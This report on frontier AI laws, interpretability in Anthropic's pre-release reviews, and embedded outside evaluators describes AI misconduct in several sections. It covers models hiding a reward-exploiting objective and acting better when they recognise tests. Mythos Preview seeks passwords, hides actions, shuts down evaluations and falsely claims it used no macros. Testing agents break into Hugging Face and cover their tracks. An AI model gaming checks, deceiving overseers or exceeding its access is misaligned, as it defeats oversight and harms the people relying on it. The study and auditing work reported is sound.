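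The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", arguing that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Supporters replied that business couldn't work without audited financial statements and that registration was a good first step. The history of accounting gives some support to both sides. Britain's short-lived audit law of 1844 shows the danger of requiring audits before there are enough competent auditors. But accountants developed their standards while companies were already buying audits, so waiting for finished standards could mean a long delay.

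California is at least trying to identify competent auditors before requiring audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois will require its first audits a year before California's registry has to open.

### Whether any law requires a look inside the model

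None of the six texts appears to require anyone to examine a model's internal computations. SB 53 requires only a framework and a report, and New York requires the same. Illinois adds an audit, but it seems to be a check on compliance rather than a prescribed technical examination. SB 813 lets the verifiers choose their methods. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and interpretability has none yet.

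The European Code comes closest to requiring an interpretability review. It requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate, so a team can have a claim to white-box access. But the Code accepts many kinds of evaluation, including question sets, adversarial testing and trials with people, and a company can comply without an interpretability review if its other methods are good enough.

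The American framework laws mostly hold a company to its own stated method, while the European rules also hold it to the state of the art, a standard that can rise without a new law. If several leading labs reviewed the internals of every model and regularly found problems that other tests missed, a rival that skipped this review would have trouble claiming that its evaluations were state of the art. What a few companies did voluntarily could then become a duty for the rest. This possibility also gives a lab that dislikes the practice a reason to argue that it is still experimental.

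### Immature methods and easy promises

The best argument against prescribing a method in law is that lawmakers could easily pick a bad one. In the *Pando* experiment, most white-box tools did no better than plain questioning when models explained themselves truthfully. A law requiring one of those tools would have made labs pay for it and report the results even after researchers had found something better.

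A precise legal threshold for interpretability reviewers' readings would be hard to justify, because reviewers have no regular way to find out when they are wrong. The Basle Committee set a numerical test for banks' risk models while methods were still unsettled, but a bank can compare its model with its actual losses every day, so it eventually finds out if the model is poor.

A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework would sensibly replace "we will review every model's internals" with "we may use interpretability where useful". Outsiders can see such vagueness when frameworks are public, and a lab that sells to cautious customers may still want to promise more, but few customers can judge whether an interpretability promise is worth anything.

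Labs can also keep ambitious promises out of the document they write to comply with the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Labs have ordinary reasons to do this, since a legal document and a statement of a company's aims have different readers. But the state may then be able to enforce only the more cautious document.

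Local Law 144 offers evidence for both sides. It prescribed a metric that auditors could calculate without learning much about whether a tool worked well. It also let employers decide whether it covered them, and few published anything. This suggests that lawmakers should be strict about who must report and what they must disclose, but more flexible about assessment methods.

SB 53 already requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarise how far outside assessors were involved. Developers don't have to use assessors, but a lab that used none has to reveal it. A similar rule could require each lab to disclose whether it had examined the model's internals before release, what it found and what it could not check. This would add little burden and would not commit labs to a particular tool. It would also let journalists and customers see which labs had skipped the review, which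 is how outside expectations of system cards developed.

### No federal override by December 2026

Nearly all the leading American labs are subject to several of these laws and would rather follow one set of rules. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the template shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Other parts of the industry want Congress to override state laws, but it had not done so by the start of December 2026.

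The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit such laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September does not override state laws.

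Federal pressure can still stop a state bill. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed public safety plans and incident reports for large developers, and a House committee passed his bill without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter probably contributed, though it may not have been the only cause. Fiefia plans to bring the proposal back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

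In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have led the main attempt at a national law. Their discussion draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have required twice-yearly audits of the leading labs (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.

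On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover developers of models above 10^26 operations and bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

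Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group in that headline, argues that differing state rules are especially expensive for small companies. This objection is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general, because the frontier laws' main duties start at $500 million in revenue. In response to a three-year freeze, Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and how quickly Anthropic has been revising its own policy lends his point some support.

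The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. Which version passes could determine whether a state can go beyond the labs' own methods. For example, the July bill would probably prevent a state from requiring interpretability reviews by outside auditors, which Trahan's revision would probably allow.

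## Interpretability enters release reviews, 2025–2026

No frontier AI law clearly requires a lab to examine its models' internals, but in 2025 Anthropic began doing so before releases. By then its researchers had some evidence that this could uncover a problem someone had deliberately hidden.

### Searching for a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They built a model with a known fault and asked other researchers to find it. AI companies often train models using a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Marks's team made up 52 errors in this scoring, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their model on documents describing the errors. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The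 finished model also exploited the errors it had not been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

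The successful teams' methods included a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many patterns called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The teams also searched the training data and tried prompts designed to make the model misbehave.

This result was encouraging but is easy to overstate. The successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, including access to training data that contained the documents about scoring errors. A team could make a lot of progress just by finding those documents. Only one team lacked these advantages, so its failure may also have been partly bad luck. Because every team received the same faulty model, the exercise couldn't show how often such an investigation would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

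The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a harder exercise in December 2025. One team trained some models to underperform on tests, and a second team had to distinguish them from ordinary models. The second team could not do so reliably, even when it examined the models' internals.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the hidden-objective exercise in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He set the company a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is much more demanding than making interpretability reviews routine, because a lab could review every model for years with tools that miss most problems.

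### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company looked for hidden goals, deception, blackmail, deliberate underperformance on tests and several other kinds of misconduct, mainly by studying the model's behaviour. The assessment had no separate section on interpretability. One team wrote a report on the model's dangerous abilities, a second team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safeguards the release needed. That process had no obvious place for findings about the model's internals.

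The first white-box section appeared four months later, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had audited a frontier language model this way before its release. The section is about 26 pages long and mostly concerns whether the model behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. As training went on, the model remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it said this. Testers could exclude those answers and judge the model on the rest, but the rest might include tests it had recognised without saying so.

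The researchers first compared snapshots of the model saved at different points in post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity had changed most. On tests of misbehaviour, the ten features whose activity had grown most included several for fake or fictional content, but on ordinary documents feature activity had hardly changed. For one set of tests, the researchers measured activity only while the model was processing the prompt, so the growth there could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

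A second method exaggerated the difference between two versions of the model. A language model gives each possible next word a score, known as a logit, and the researchers combined the scores of an old and a new version:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the old version gives the word "test" a score of 1 and the new version gives it 2. With α set to 1, the amplified score is 2 + 1 × (2 − 1) = 3, so the word becomes more likely than in either version. Amplified models more often mentioned that they were being tested, and did so earlier in their answers. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 did not mention the test but the amplified version did, which suggests the tendency was already present in Sonnet 4.5's scores.

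In the most informative experiment, the researchers took 14 patterns that seemed related to recognising a test and suppressed them one at a time while the model worked through situations where it could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Ten of the patterns were sparse autoencoder features. The researchers derived the other four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

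| Set of tests | Answers that mentioned being tested, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with a pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented workplace temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Between 0% and about 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the workplace tests, suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. But the 9% is the highest figure from 14 attempts, and most patterns gave 5% or less. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time on the same tests with nothing suppressed, and over 40% of the time on research sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 therefore looked like a real improvement, but a smaller one than its perfect scores suggested.

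The effect also appeared in longer simulated tasks. In one, the model managed a mine and discovered that the mine's waste was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it identified the situation as a test and refused to take part. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it kept pursuing production after reports of patients with arsenic poisoning. A single transcript could be chance, but across 50 scenarios, suppressing this feature raised the average score for worrying behaviour much more than suppressing random features did.

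Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. It suggested that recognising a test might simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent, and most of the new misbehaviour involved following harmful instructions. This explanation is more reassuring than deliberate deception, but the tests would still have underestimated how often the model might do harm in real use. Recognition also explained only part of the model's behaviour. In 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, with nothing suppressed, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

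None of this seems to have influenced the release. Anthropic chose the model's safeguards based on automated capability tests, and its account of that decision does not mention interpretability. Anthropic did recommend that white-box audits "become a standard component" of pre-release safety evaluations.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic continued to study evaluation awareness, its term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs trace how some features lead to others and then to an answer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic later renamed its version an activation verbalizer, to distinguish its training method from another research team's.

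That same month, Anthropic for the first time required an alignment review before staff could widely use a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Early results had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For 24 hours, only a small group could use it while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests. In one, an automated audit, they suppressed the model's patterns for recognising tests. Research leaders received a single recommendation and then allowed internal use, which began on 24 February.

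The review missed the worst problems. Early versions of the model later searched for passwords they were not supposed to have and, in rare cases, hid what they had done. One shut down other researchers' evaluations. Anthropic explained that the 24-hour review had included too few of the long tasks in which such behaviour appeared, and that the short deadline had led reviewers to focus on blatant failures. It promised to repeat the review for future models and to rehearse it on earlier snapshots.

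Interpretability proved more useful once there were incidents to investigate. The Mythos Preview card has a white-box section of about 32 pages, which includes results from a new system for screening training transcripts. The system flagged a transcript if a feature linked to a concern such as deception or unsafe behaviour reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Software then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the harmless ones, such as stories with a deceitful character, and people read the most worrying groups.

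The model's internal activations sometimes suggested a motive that its text did not reveal. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros, which are small automated scripts. It used them anyway and added a non-functional line to the program declaring that it had used none. The activation verbalizer described this as a trick to get past an automatic check, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned one. Someone reading only the transcript could have taken the false line for a mistake. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning had caused the model to write the line.

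The section also has the company's first estimate of how often a model recognised tests without mentioning it. The estimate varies greatly depending on whether one counts turns, conversations or investigations. In the automated audits, the verbalizer or the model's own text indicated recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without any remark by the model. Unspoken recognition appeared in about 29% of whole conversations and over half of complete investigations, although some of those investigations ended with a debriefing that openly discussed the test. In a sample of ordinary coding work by Anthropic's staff, the verbalizer found signs of recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns, so it was not reporting recognition indiscriminately.

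Suppressing the relevant patterns made an early version of Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse, but it still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 did with nothing suppressed. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, not because of the white-box results. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from the model's misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. It counted the white-box work on Anthropic's recent models as a little further reassurance, but called the amount of that work "limited".

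### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after the Mythos Preview card. The white-box section of the Opus 4.7 card had the same title as the earlier one and opened with "As in the Claude Mythos Preview System Card", which presented the screening as a repeat of an existing procedure. This wording is weak evidence that the screening had become routine, because the cards came out so close together and much the same people had probably prepared both sections with the same tools.

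The repeat produced a finding that ordinary tests would have missed. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned an evaluation, so the text alone would have given a tester little reason to worry. But suppressing the patterns for recognising tests increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged that this needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it.

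Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and published the model's review of it. A passage quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* lists the white-box finding among the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company. The review also described the assessment as written under time pressure and based on less evidence from internal use than some earlier ones, and longform.social reports that Anthropic broadly agreed. The finding was therefore known inside the company and to the public, but it did not hold up the release, even though it was unexpected and Anthropic had not explained it. That may have been reasonable, since a larger increase under suppression doesn't show that the model is deceptive in ordinary use.

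Claude Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Anthropic concluded that it was no more capable than the company's best model, which made its release less risky than Mythos Preview's. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the card's candour but argues that some of its conclusions are more confident than the methods justify. One complaint is that Anthropic underestimated the model's evaluation awareness. If so, the favourable results from behavioural tests deserve less trust, even if the model is safe.

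### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic appears to be the only leading lab that has regularly published long white-box sections with its releases. Other leading labs also do interpretability research but have mostly used it for other purposes.

In June 2025, OpenAI published a study of models that were trained on bad advice in one subject and then misbehaved in many others. It used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature linked to a "toxic persona" and showed that strengthening or weakening the feature changed how much a model misbehaved. In release reports, however, OpenAI has tended to look for deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In August 2025, the company reported signs of deception in 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model, compared with 4.8% for its earlier model o3.

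A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, and people without training in interpretability can check it. OpenAI has argued against penalising models for what they write there, because the models might learn to hide their intentions. But reading the chain of thought can't detect reasoning that a model never writes out, such as the reasoning the verbalizer seemed to find in the macros case. OpenAI's position may be changing, since the interpretability company Goodfire worked inside OpenAI in the second half of 2026.

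In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a test of sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful requests. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, coped better with unfamiliar kinds of request, so the team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, it argued that researchers should give up trying to reverse-engineer whole models for now and choose practical problems on which they can measure progress. One of its examples was the suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

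In January 2026, DeepMind researchers working on misuse described probes for detecting attempts to use the company's Gemini models in cyberattacks, and reported that the work had contributed to probes in publicly available versions. These probes monitor users' requests after release, whereas an interpretability review examines the model before release. The company has more reason to keep a monitor accurate than a review that a few specialists carry out every few months, because a monitor runs on every conversation and the company soon notices if it blocks too many customers.

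The three companies disagree more about whether methods this uncertain belong in a release report yet than about interpretability itself. DeepMind's results were negative for one tool on one task, and Anthropic uses probes and contrasting prompts alongside sparse autoencoders.

### Uncertain readings

The most basic objection is that nobody can be sure what the readings mean. An activation verbalizer describes a model's internal state in fluent sentences, but those descriptions can include invented details. Anthropic acknowledged this and relied on a description only if the same idea recurred, especially at several points in the text. It also compared its tools with each other, with mixed results. A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. In a case where the model deleted a test file, the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a grader, but the researchers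 found no matching feature in the sparse autoencoder, which they suspected was too small to have learned one. That may well be right, but if reviewers can always explain away a missing result like this, they will end up accepting any positive finding, even when another tool fails to confirm it.

Even when a feature is correctly labelled, a reviewer who sees it active can't tell from that alone whether the model is more likely to do something dangerous or about to refuse. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for passwords. When researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model refused to continue. Weakening the same feature also reduced the search, apparently because the idea no longer came up. In other cases, a moderate boost made misconduct more likely, but a larger one made it less likely.

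The researchers also had no standard way to decide how strongly to suppress a pattern. For Sonnet 4.5, they looked for strengths that had a visible effect without making the model incoherent, and these varied between experiments. Anthropic accepted that it needed a more systematic method. For Mythos Preview, it used one strength for every pattern, roughly the highest at which garbled answers remained negligible. Another lab could copy that rule, so it is a small step towards a written method.

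The LessWrong post on Opus 4.8 also objects that many of the evaluators come from the same model family as the model they assess, so they may agree because they share assumptions. This concern applies especially to the verbalizer used on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made from an earlier version of that model. If the earlier version had learned to describe its own misconduct in innocent terms, the verbalizer might do the same. The macros case shows that the verbalizer can produce unflattering descriptions, but not how often it fails to when it should. A blind test with planted faults, like Marks and colleagues' exercise, would show more than checking whether related tools agree.

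Anthropic's defence is that interpretability is one source of evidence among many and that the company itself published the weaknesses. That is a good defence of including the work in a system card, but it would be weaker if Anthropic started to rely on interpretability results to argue that a model is safe, because a tool that sometimes finds problems may still be poor at showing there are none. Anthropic made much the same point about Sonnet 4.5 when it warned that finding no deception-related features did not rule out deception.

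### No agreed pass mark

Anthropic has not said what result would make a model fail. It judged the 29% figure for Mythos Preview low enough, together with the other evidence, to give it a reasonably good understanding of the model's behaviour, but did not say what figure would have been too high. There is no record of how often white-box readings turn out to be wrong, as there is for banks' value-at-risk estimates.

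Anthropic could have decided in advance to fail a model if suppressing its recognition of tests led to misaligned actions in more than 5% of cases. Under that rule, Sonnet 4.5 would have failed on the workplace temptations with the most effective pattern but passed with most of the others. On the financial crimes, it would have passed with every pattern. The result would therefore have depended largely on the people who chose the scenarios and patterns.

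Anthropic has mostly compared each model with its predecessors rather than with a fixed limit. This is sensible while the methods are changing, because using the same tests on both models cancels out some of the tests' faults. But the standard is low if the previous model did poorly, and a lab can choose which comparison to emphasize. With Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had before, which counts against the model. A defender could instead point to the final level of deception, or to the model's normal behaviour, and judge the model more favourably.

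A lab could avoid some of this by deciding beforehand what an unexpected finding would trigger. For example, it might commit to a week of further tests whenever suppression has a larger effect than in the previous model. The lab could apply this rule without knowing what level is dangerous, and the rule would have applied to Opus 4.7. Some false alarms would cause delays, and staff would have an incentive to suppress patterns a little less strongly to avoid triggering the tests, so the lab would have to set the method in advance.

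### Dependence on specialists

The work also depends on a few people who can train a new sparse autoencoder for the model, check its labels, choose patterns to suppress and recognise when a result comes from damage to the model. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview needed interpretability staff at short notice, and a lab without such a team could not have repeated it.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden by having language models label most of the features, build pairs of contrasting prompts and sort flagged transcripts, so that people can concentrate on the worst cases. This makes reviews easier to repeat but gives more of the work to models from the same family as the one under review, which was the complaint about Opus 4.8. Using another company's model for some of the labelling might help, but the lab would then have to show some of its most sensitive material to a competitor's system.

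Regular use also creates a risk that developers will train models to produce clean readings rather than behave better. Anthropic reported that it never used feature activations directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview. It did sometimes fix training problems that the screening had found, which is a major purpose of screening. But over many models, such fixes could select for problems that the tools can't detect, so a lab would need to keep some tests secret from its training staff.

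### The five signs at each lab

Anthropic comes closest to doing the review for every major release. Between September 2025 and April 2026 it reported white-box work on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and in June it mentioned interpretability in the summary of the Mythos 5 card. The experiments on Mythos Preview followed the same general method as those on Opus 4.6, and the 24-hour review brought interpretability staff into a process with a set form. But the cards only record what the company did, without committing it to a minimum review, a budget or a named owner for the next model.

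Interpretability has had limited power to delay releases so far. The 24-hour review, which included interpretability, did block the use of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's internal coding tools, so in principle a bad result could have prolonged the wait. There is no public record of a white-box finding delaying a release, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with one unresolved. There is also no evidence of what would happen if the leading interpretability researchers left. Amodei's support probably protects the work for now, but it also makes the work dependent on him.

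OpenAI's regular check for deception is to read the model's chain of thought. That practice could itself meet several of the signs, since OpenAI can repeat it for each reasoning model and reports the results. Interpretability at OpenAI looks more like a research programme that the company could bring into reviews. Google DeepMind has explained more fully than either company when a white-box tool is worth using. Its misuse probes are part of a working product, where they have an owner and a daily use, but people deciding on a release can't use them to tell whether the model itself is deceptive.

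At all three labs, outside expectation is the weakest sign that the practice is becoming standard. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew complaints in 2025, but releases without a white-box section do not seem to have drawn similar complaints.

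## Incidents bring outside evaluators into the labs, July–December 2026

### Four levels of assurance

At the start of 2026, outsiders mostly had to take a lab's word for how it had tested a model. In January, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and examine its practices as well as its models. They also defined four AI Assurance Levels so that readers could tell a quick audit from a thorough one.

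Higher levels give auditors more access and more time, and let them be more confident in their conclusions. At Level 1, auditors study one system for a few weeks with limited access, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, they spend months examining the company as a whole. They see more internal records and talk to staff, so they rely less on the company's word. Level 3 takes much longer and requires enough access to catch most serious omissions. Level 4 is continuous, and its conclusions should hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

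Suppose a lab claims to do an interpretability review of every model. A Level 1 auditor might read one of the reviews and question the people who wrote it. At Level 2, the auditor could compare several reviews with the original readings and rerun some of the tests. A Level 3 auditor would follow the reviews as they happened, including reviews of models that only staff use. At Level 4, the auditor would also need proof that the lab later used the same weights it had reviewed, and how to provide that proof is still largely a research problem. Brundage and colleagues recommended Level 1 as a starting point and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

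METR was already doing some of this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved any non-public information that went into the public version. METR still criticized companies' work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of using AI for AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, and it had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Finding weaknesses in an argument takes less access than finding out what is true, and METR later returned to Anthropic to investigate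 the facts.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself for a long time. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but an investigation by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents also tried to cover their tracks during that summer's hacks.

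The three investigators had very little time to read thousands of records, which made their access much less useful. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but Greenblatt was criticising his own team's tools.

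METR and Redwood also tried a longer arrangement, in which each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to study how the company monitored its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had, which left readers unable to judge how complete the summary was.

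### Pledges in September and a voluntary accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems, records and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said that evaluators would have "employee-like access".

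Both companies had already worked with outside evaluators for years, but the breach probably made those arrangements look inadequate. Once Amodei had made his pledge, Altman would probably have found it awkward to offer less. That looks like imitation, and a company can copy another's announcement more easily than the evaluation practices behind it.

On 29 September, the two companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also falls short of what Altman had promised, because a company can have an independent assessment without giving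 the assessors employee-level access. Illinois law will require an independent audit, but not until 2028.

### Anthropic hires Accenture

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced an arrangement with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year. The field has few evaluators, and the money could pay to train many more.

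The funding also creates a difficulty, because Accenture will be assessing the client that pays it. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although it thinks that funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. A pool would resemble the central fund in Gujarat that paid the pollution auditors who reported more truthfully.

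Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude so that they could help companies adopt it. Accenture could lose some of this business if its report made Claude look unsafe, much as an unfavorable audit of Enron would have put Arthur Andersen's consulting fees at risk.

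On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators not be owned or governed by AI companies, not do other significant business with them, and not accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. But it has seen AI used in practice at many large companies, and it can supply far more people than a small non-profit. The conflict of interest would matter less if Faculty could publish its findings freely, but Anthropic said in October that all its evaluators except METR still had more limited access and publication rights.

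### METR moves into Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff could share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (how the network is arranged).

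The last exception could matter for interpretability, because reviewers who record activations usually need to know which part of the network the activations came from. METR could probably rerun Anthropic's existing tools, but might struggle to build a different tool to check them.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted material. METR had to negotiate for such terms. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. It also reported that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its own proposal, which included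 private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so a very critical review might never appear. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

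Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful but flattering to Anthropic, which invited METR in. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose its examiner or black out parts of the findings. Even government supervision has limits, as JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 showed.

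METR's own independence is also in dispute. It takes no funding from AI companies or their executives and is using its own money for the work at Anthropic, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies have also given it access and tokens, the units that measure model use. METR can't do this research without access and tokens, so a lab could hurt it by withdrawing them. Friendships and shared views can also soften a judgement, though METR's critical review in May is some evidence that they had not done so.

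### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

The fullest example of deep access so far is a separate project that began before Amodei's pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because models that help build their successors could become dangerous sooner than anyone had planned for. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with researchers.

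In its report, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

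Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said its own estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so nobody without inside access could have calculated it. Access to the training records also let METR rule out one obvious explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic's computing power had begun to grow faster. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of this number.

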